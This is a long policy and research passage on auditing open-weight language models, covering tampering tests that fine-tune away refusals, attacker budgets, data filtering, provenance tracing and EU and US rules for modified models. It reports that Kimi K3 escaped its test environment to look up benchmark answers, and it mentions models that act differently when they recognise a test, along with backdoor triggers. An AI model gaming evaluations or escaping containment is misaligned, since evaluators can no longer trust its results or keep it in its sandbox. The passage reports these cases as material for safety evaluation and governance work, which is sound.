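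Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of other open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. But an attacker can train the model to stop refusing and to get better at the harmful task, so a tampering test has to cover both.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could make it less safe without noticing. An audit should therefore test the model after a few ordinary modifications as well as hostile ones.

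### The audit step by step

There is no standard procedure for tampering tests, as Casper and colleagues note, but the published studies suggest this order:

1. Choose the threat. Helping a beginner make a known biological weapon and helping an experienced hacking group attack more targets need different tests, because the beginner lacks knowledge and the group lacks time.
2. Set the attacker's budget, meaning the money, skill, data and computing power the tester may use.
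3. Test the model as published, then modify it within that budget and repeat the same tests.
4. Compare both results with models that people can already use, to estimate the marginal risk.
5. Decide whether to publish the weights, retrain the model, restrict access or withhold it, using limits fixed before the tests began.

The attacker's budget matters a great deal in these tests. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to an AI developer. OpenAI assumed an attacker near the top of this range, with technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. At the chip price Heim assumed, a million dollars buys about 556,000 H100-hours, or 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP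 at 40% utilisation. That is nearly eight times the level above which the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose.

A tester's budget should match that of the most capable group likely to share its work, even if the threat identified in step 1 is a beginner, because one capable team can republish a model without its safeguards. A tester with a smaller budget learns only what weaker attackers could do.

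The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails a task n times in a row, and the attempts are independent, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task ten times without succeeding, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 failures without a success. Even with a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

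### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

For comparison, OpenAI used o3, a closed model that it had rated below "high" capability under its own safety policy. In biology, "high" means a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. Most of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing and its use of a web browser.

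In cybersecurity, the modifications hardly helped. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so OpenAI gained nothing by removing its refusals. The modified model scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

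On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the published gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. That conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the model.

The comparison with other open models was cautious because OpenAI modified only its own model. gpt-oss would probably have stood out less if OpenAI had modified the others too. The estimate of what gpt-oss could do in the worst case was less cautious. OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools, and it did not try restoring the material it had filtered out of the original training data. A more determined attacker might have made the model more capable. SecureBio and the evaluation group METR gave feedback, but OpenAI set the standard and made the decision.

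The standard of comparison is also out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI chose to treat its closed product ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months in biology, roughly as they do in general ability and hacking, an open model could have reached that level between November 2025 and May 2026.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025 and found a tampering test only for gpt-oss. The documentation for six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none of the documentation mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have done these things without reporting them.

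### Making safeguards harder to remove

Many researchers have tried to make safeguards survive tampering by training finished models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore dangerous behaviour. They often report that a defence withstands fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

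This is a good reason to have someone other than the inventor test a defence. Such testing also matters more as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For others, software removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, and in one version a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents to keep harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering with the AI reviewer took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

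The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on questions about threat-related biology. They withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a leading defence added after training.

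Those 10,000 steps, however, took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The attack used 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the architecture formula, less than 0.06% of the model's original training compute. The attacker in OpenAI's study, with a million-dollar budget, could afford to train the model from scratch without the filter about 35 times. Filtering the training data of a model this small therefore cannot stop an attacker with that much money. Filtering could do more to protect a large model that few people can afford to reproduce, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test one.

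The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a document. Combining the filter with a defence added after training helped, but no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has already found such a document can read it without a model. But experts search for and use technical documents better than beginners do, and models with expert knowledge may likewise do so better than models without it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

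The study also shows how easily a poor test can mislead an auditor. The questions came from a public multiple-choice benchmark with four options each, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer from the options alone.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. One likely reason is that half the material was still there. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering depend on how a developer does it, and complain that developers disclose too little for a proper comparison.

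### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. In October 2026, Moonshot tried to filter it from a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

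It then measured the effect on its own test, in which models try to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model gets three attempts at a task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
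| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model is still very good at writing attacks on recently disclosed flaws. When Moonshot launched the model in October, it promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

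Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the limits of hacking ability through open weights. It says K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access also helps defenders, for example by letting them check old code. Few developers publish such a clear principle, or a comparison with and without a safeguard. But as Maier notes, outsiders cannot check the result of an internal test. The principle would also let developers release open models as dangerous as closed ones, as long as they waited a few months.

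The comparison shows how two versions trained by Moonshot performed. It does not test tampering, so it does not show how much of the missing 9.5 points someone could restore by training the released model further. An auditor would want that figure before giving the company much credit for the cuts.

### Tests by outside evaluators

Once developers publish weights, governments and private groups can run their own tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and compared it with three DeepSeek models, gpt-oss and two closed American models. CAISI reports these scores on two hacking benchmarks:

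| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The ranking depends on the benchmark. Kimi K2 Thinking is 8.3 points ahead of gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, which uses flaws in real web applications, but 9.5 points behind on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A developer that could choose the benchmark could make either model look safer. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 more than doubled its Cybench score, so an audit of the original would soon have been out of date.

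CAISI also looked at how widely people were using the model. A month after release, Hugging Face users had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking a tenth as often as R1 at the same point, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Such figures help a government decide which models to examine first.

CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the latest closed models at hacking. On the tests of writing attacks, K3 scored 32.2%, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the American models reached 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards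 for the comparison, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do.

They also gave K3 a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network and let it attempt a 32-step attack. It succeeded once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

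AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. Import AI (2026) reports that AISI placed DeepSeek's V4-Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short tests. A private evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), attributes the best closed models' remaining lead mainly to reliability over long operations, and less to basic cybersecurity knowledge.

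The July assessment is a useful example of testing before release, because outsiders had eleven days to examine K3 while Moonshot could still hold back the weights. But eleven days is short for a full tampering test, and Moonshot had no obligation to wait for the results.

### What access to the weights adds

An auditor with only API access can send a model questions and read its answers. With the weights, the auditor can also fine-tune the model, examine its internal calculations and look for knowledge that does not appear in its answers. Tse and colleagues say audits of open-weight models require this full access because attackers will have it too.

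The results are also easier to repeat, because published weights stay the same, while a company can change or withdraw the model behind its API. Two teams can test the same weights years apart and work out why their results differ, if they record their tools, settings and number of attempts.

A model's weights don't show which data the developer used, which tests it ran but didn't report, or who approved the release. To learn this, auditors need the kind of inside access that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Auditors are most useful when they have both the weights and the developer's records before the developer uploads the model.

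### What a tampering test can miss

A test can only measure abilities that today's methods bring out. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. On Moonshot's test, that training raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5% before the cuts. Someone with K3's weights, enough compute and a similar training method might have achieved a similar gain, which would have been hard to predict from K3's scores. Moonshot has not disclosed how much compute the extra training took, so it is hard to say which attackers would have enough.

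Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or release plans change substantially. Auditors of open-weight models should also repeat the tests when better ways of improving a finished model appear, even if the published weights haven't changed.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, or exploit loopholes in it. Hiding an ability makes a model look safer than it is, and finding the answers makes it look more capable. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped its test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI had tried to prevent models from looking up answers in the gpt-oss study by blocking websites with solutions, and saw no cheating.

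Hidden behaviours are harder to rule out. Someone can train a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger. A tester who never uses the trigger will see nothing wrong. Open-weight models are especially exposed because they often pass through several developers, any of whom could add a backdoor after the original audit.

There is also no agreed standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release openly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. They propose wider access for models that developers can show to be safe, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

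### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into a release procedure is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It is voluntary. It covers open-weight models close to the frontier and asks developers to consider four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people will use the model;
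- the threat source, meaning who might misuse it and with what resources;
- the enabling capability, meaning what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights;
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can prevent or absorb the harm.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can tolerate. The same model could therefore become safer to publish if, for example, DNA suppliers had to screen every order for dangerous sequences.

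Developers should start testing open-weight models at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because they cannot rely on monitoring users or closing accounts. Suppose a company runs its full set of hacking tests on a closed model once it scores 60% on a quick preliminary test. For an open model, it might start at 40%. (Both figures are invented, since the framework gives none.)

After testing modified versions and comparing them with existing models, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

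| Zone | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Risk tolerable only with additional measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Risk unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess |

In the yellow zone, a developer might widen access in steps, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Each stage before the last gives it a chance to find problems and stop. It loses that chance when it uploads the weights, so the value of a staged release depends on the evidence the developer requires before the upload.

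Researchers have also proposed ways to give people only partial access to a model. A developer could keep some of its layers on its own servers, for example, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how easily an attacker could reconstruct them, and the constant communication with those servers slows the model down. Encryption could let people run a model without seeing its weights, but current systems handle only tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

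The framework could already serve auditors well as a checklist. They could check whether a developer tested modified versions, considered all four dimensions, compared the model with suitable alternatives and recorded why it chose a zone. Documentation covering these points would be a clear improvement on what most open-weight models have.

It is too vague to serve as a pass-or-fail standard, because two competent auditors could follow it carefully and disagree. It describes four kinds of attacker but sets no budget for any of them. It also gives no minimum number of attempts and no score separating one zone from another. It refers to a companion framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab for the outcomes it considers unacceptable, and has developers weigh the four dimensions in a "holistic judgment".

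Its approach to outside audits is also weak. Tse and colleagues call for a third-party audit and the most intensive testing when an open model exceeds the best closed ones. Models that match the closed frontier would get standard tests, and those well below it would get less testing. Since the leading open models trail by several months, few releases would need an outside audit, even if the models were dangerous in absolute terms. The same releases are supposed to get continuous monitoring afterwards, which Tse and colleagues describe as very limited for open weights.

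The framework also leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That may be a fair comparison, but an auditor would need another standard to check for loss-of-control risk. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, is one of the companies that would have to follow it. Its experience makes the advice more practical, but an independent body should set the pass marks.

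Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a good trial case for the framework. Moonshot could argue for the green zone, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the same test and the best closed models are further ahead. A stricter auditor could choose the yellow zone, because the model solves 81% of the tasks and nobody has reported what it can do after tampering. The framework supports both arguments and doesn't settle which is right.

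## Tracing modified copies and assigning responsibility for them

An audit applies to one set of weights. When someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses those weights, users of the new copy need to know where it came from and what changed before they can rely on the audit. Hosting platforms show some of this information, but the uploader supplies it and usually nobody checks it.

### How many copies there are

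Hugging Face had more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, including more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's autumn survey. The August survey, quoted by Constellation Research, found 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Alibaba puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), possibly because it counts other platforms or uses a broader definition.

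Hugging Face's records don't show where many modified models came from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the platform name a parent model. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, but the label is optional, so a missing label doesn't show whether a model was derived from another.

Where labels exist, researchers can build family trees of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg did this in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), using data on 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 known derivatives in a tree spanning five generations. On average, a derivative's description is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions written partly or wholly by software. Later generations matter because people use them. *Economies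 of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice.

Some derivatives also drop their parent's licence terms. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parents and derivatives and found a different licence on 15% of them (about 48,000). Most changes loosened the terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, restricts some uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the agreement. When the licence changed, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

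More terms disappear when programmers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Even permissive licences require users to keep the licence text and copyright notice, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models it covered lacked the full text. Only 5.75% of the applications using models with complete documents kept the models' notices.

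A developer that bans weapons research in its licence therefore can't assume that later users will see the ban. The original terms may still bind those users, but a company that downloads a relabelled copy in good faith has no easy way to find out.

### Four ways to trace a copy

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported errors | After fine-tuning, merging or compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared family tree | The uploader's label | Most models name no parent | Works only if every uploader fills in the label |
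| Origin test | Part of both models' weights | None in one small trial | Usually still works |
| Planted fingerprint | The developer's secret key | No standard benchmark | Depends on the design and the changes |
| Output watermark | A text sample and usually a key | Depends on text length and cut-off | Often becomes undetectable |

**Declared family trees** are easy to trace, because a program only has to follow the labels from each model to its parent. They help when uploaders are honest, but they can't settle a dispute, since someone who copies a model without permission can leave the label blank or name a different parent.

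**Origin tests** compare models' weights. A dispute in July 2025 showed why a neutral test would help. An anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro model closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how the spread of the weights varied from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's files then went offline, so outsiders couldn't easily repeat the analysis.

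Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool for such cases. It works in four steps:

1. It reads samples from fixed positions in the suspect model's files. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes, instead of a 15-gigabyte download.
2. It calculates four kinds of measurement, including the layer-by-layer spread used in the Pangu dispute.
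3. It compares the results with stored measurements from 37 well-known base models.
4. It reports a verdict, such as "fine-tune" or "no match", with a probability. Below 90%, it doesn't name a parent.

One of the measurements is the cosine similarity between two lists of sampled weights, x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The result is close to 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy scores close to 1, and a compressed copy does too. A version of Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

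Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose developers had documented their origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified all 13 true pairs and raised no false alarms on the other 107. These results are good, but the trial was small. If the pairs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.8%, and the tool could miss up to 21% of derivatives (both at 95% confidence). Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the tool would wrongly link 3,000 of 3 million models to a parent, so a platform should treat a match as a reason to investigate.

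Merged models are harder because they have several parents. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is the sample from a possible parent, and each α is that parent's share. The tool finds the shares that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares.

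Fine-tuning a merged model weakens the evidence of the merge. The tool measures how much better several parents fit the weights than one parent. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge with later fine-tuning scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune scores about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little. The cut-off is 0.3, which leaves a narrow margin between the last two cases.

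Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because the student may share none of the teacher's weights. A determined person can also disguise a copy's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir combine several measurements to make disguising a copy harder, but don't claim to prevent it. Other researchers compare models' answers, which also works when a company offers a copy only through an API.

Casper and colleagues considered it impractical to trace a whole platform with the methods they had, partly because of the number of comparisons. Sampling a small part of each model makes it more realistic. At two minutes per model, scanning 3 million models would take 100,000 hours on one connection, or about six weeks on 100. A platform could limit the comparisons to the roughly 1,500 mainline models that Lambert and Brand (2026) treat as the foundation of the open ecosystem. At 1.5 megabytes per model, the reference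 data would take about 2.3 gigabytes. These comparisons would identify the original base model, but not which later copy introduced a dangerous change.

**Planted fingerprints** are marks that a developer adds to a model before release. The developer might train the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the weights. To test a suspect copy, the developer enters the prompt or looks for the pattern.

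Suppose a developer plants ten secret answers, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each one. If the developer requires all ten to match, a false alarm is practically impossible. But fine-tuning may erase some of the answers. If the developer therefore accepts three matches out of ten, about 1 unrelated model in 9,000 will pass by chance, or roughly 340 in a collection of 3 million. (The figures are invented and assume that the answers are independent.)

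Some fingerprints resist removal, but Casper and colleagues say these are still vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of changes. Researchers also lack a standard benchmark for testing fingerprints against realistic sequences of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning.

**Output watermarks** mark the text a model produces. In a common design, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word and nudges the model towards one half. A detector with the key then counts the words from the favoured half:

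z = (s − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of words and s is the number of those words from the favoured half. In 200 words of ordinary text, s should be about 100. If s is 140, z is about 5.7, a score that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million texts. Short or heavily edited passages give weaker evidence.

Adding a watermark during text generation works well when a company controls the software, but someone who runs an open-weight model can use different software. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which fine-tuning, merging and compression made such watermarks undetectable. Tse and colleagues therefore count the lack of enforceable labels on AI-generated content among the risks of open release.

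Developers of open-weight models rarely report using any of these tools. Casper and colleagues checked ten model families for tampering tests, and none of those families' developers mentions these tools.

If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, tracing could help a platform alert the owners of its known derivatives. But an origin test doesn't show whether a change was harmful. A copy trained on hospital notes and a copy trained to answer dangerous requests could both appear as ordinary fine-tunes of the same model, and someone would have to test how they behave to tell them apart.

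### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is responsible for it. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the European Commission's guidelines include a rule of thumb that the modifier probably becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

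If the modifier trains all the parameters, it can compare numbers of tokens. By the architecture formula, the ratio is:

(6 · P · D_new) / (6 · P · D_original) = D_new / D_original

For a model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the threshold is therefore 5.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which is a lot for most companies, reaches only about 1/5,200 of that threshold.

The examples below show how the rule would treat changes described earlier if a different company had made them:

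| Change | Share of original compute | Provider by the rule of thumb? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training that turned Kimi K2 into K2.5 | About 97% | Yes |
| Later training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the updated R1 | About 21% | No |
| Hostile fine-tuning in the *Deep Ignorance* study | Less than 0.06% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens after 15.6 trillion | About 0.006% | No |

The second row is a problem for the rule, because the updated R1 scored 9 points higher than V3 on Epoch AI's index. The rule catches large-scale retraining, but not changes that use less compute and still make a model much more capable or remove its safeguards. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Because the threshold is only a rule of thumb, the Commission could still argue that a smaller change had significantly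 altered a model's systemic risk.

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally. Training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

Modifiers sometimes can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took. The guidelines then provide two fallback thresholds:

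- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original is a systemic-risk model;
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it is any other general-purpose model.

Mistral Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters and an undisclosed training token count. A modifier would reach the fallback threshold after training it on about 13.6 trillion tokens if the model poses systemic risk, or about 136 billion if it doesn't. A company planning to train it on 500 billion tokens would therefore need to know which class the model was in.

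The fallback also usually sets a stricter limit than the actual figure would. A company modifying an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could use up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP if it knew that figure, but only 3.3 × 10^22 if it didn't. An original developer that keeps the figure secret can therefore create duties for the companies that build on its model.

New providers have to document only their own changes, and their copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data they added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the new version is too, and its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and meet the other duties for such models.

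The rule leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total to train V4-Pro, and another company trained it further with 5 × 10^23. The new version would have taken 1.02 × 10^25, enough to presume systemic risk if one provider had done all the training. But the second company would have used only about 5% of the original compute, so by the rule of thumb it would not become the provider, and DeepSeek would not be responsible for a change that the other company made independently.

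### Modified models under the American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have no one-third rule, and their laws do not make clear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the original developer's compute as its own. The wording of the California and New York laws suggests that it need not, while a court in Illinois could more easily decide that it must.

The two readings would produce very different results for a model originally trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations:

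| Operations the second company adds | EU provider by the rule of thumb? | State frontier developer, counting only its own compute | State frontier developer, counting the original too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither reading is satisfactory, because the first would exempt companies that change a model substantially and the second would cover a business that fine-tuned a model for only a few hours.

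Another clause of California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This clause doesn't make anyone a frontier developer, so it applies only to companies that already qualify as one.

### Should people who modify models have duties of their own?

The main argument for placing duties on those who modify a model is that rules for the original developer may achieve little if anyone can undo its safeguards. The modifier knows what data it used and what it wanted the model to do, which the original developer usually doesn't. The Commission accepts that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. A company that trains an open model to be much better at hacking is also in the best position to test the result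 before publishing it.

The main argument against requiring paperwork for every modified copy is the number of people it would affect. If 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day and each needs ten hours of paperwork, the total is 2,000 hours a day, or full-time work for about 250 people. Most of that work would cover harmless changes, such as compressing a model or adapting it to another language. Volunteers and small companies would give up some useful projects, while people who deliberately remove safeguards would ignore the rules.

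Governments can instead require the original developer to test, before publishing the weights, how others might modify the model. This involves far fewer companies, but the developer can't anticipate every modification, and the duty would give it a reason to restrict changes that most users make safely. Governments can also publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to a person who modifies a model and causes harm, though liability encourages care mainly among companies that have money and a reputation to lose.

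Rules based on what was changed would suit open-weight models better than rules based only on compute. Regulators could require anyone who publishes a modified model to name the parent model, keep its licence and briefly describe the change. This would take minutes, and a platform could check the stated parent with an origin test. Regulators could also require testing by organisations that deliberately remove safeguards or train a powerful model for a dangerous skill such as hacking. They would have to define those categories carefully, because security researchers do both for good reasons.

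### Who answers for an anonymous upload

Suppose someone using a false name uploads a version of a leading open model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. An origin test may identify the base model, but it won't identify the uploader. The hosting platform may have an email address and connection records. Investigators could request these through legal channels, but they may not reveal who the uploader is.

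EU law on general-purpose models gives little help in assigning responsibility for a modified copy. The uploader probably used far less than a third of the original model's training compute, which is the Commission's threshold for treating a modifier as a provider. A model also counts as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a hobbyist's upload may not be. For a group project, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but an informal group may not have one. Neither the platform nor the original developer is the provider of the modified copy.

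A company that builds the anonymous copy into a product is easier to hold responsible because it has a name and customers. Under the AI Act, it may be the provider of the resulting AI system, with any duties that apply to that kind of system. It can also refuse to use models of unknown origin. A person who runs the copy privately to commit a crime is responsible for that crime under criminal law, but the police would first have to find them.

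## What the requirements mean for publishing and distributing weights

A regulator that learns about a dangerous model before its weights are public can try to stop the upload. Once the weights are public, it can act only against people and companies it can identify, such as the developer, a hosting platform or a business that uses the model, and it cannot reach the copies on private computers. The dispute over compulsory audits is largely about whether the chance to act before an upload justifies the burden that audits place on developers and users.

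### What a regulator can do about a failed or missing audit

| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on a model already published |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the release | Developer | None |
| EU order to restrict, withdraw or recall | Developer | Ends the developer's own distribution in the EU |
| Removal from a hosting platform | Platform | Makes new copies harder to find |
| Removal from a cloud service | Company running the model | Users need their own or rented chips |
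| Procurement bar | Government contractors | Removes some users |
| Export control | Company sending the model abroad | None under current US rules |

Delay is the most useful of these for open weights, but American officials have little clear power to order it. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, the White House shortened a planned 90-day review of frontier models to 30 days after industry leaders objected. The final order bars compulsory licences, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argues that the unpublished federal framework works as a licensing system anyway. The government also informally asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, a closed model, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The August framework exempts open-weight models,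 even though delay matters most for them.

### EU orders to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest power to act against a model. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has shown to be a serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

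The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. Its powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of these to a copy that someone else has downloaded. The developer can still delete its own uploads, close its API to European customers, ask cloud companies to stop running the model, and warn users.

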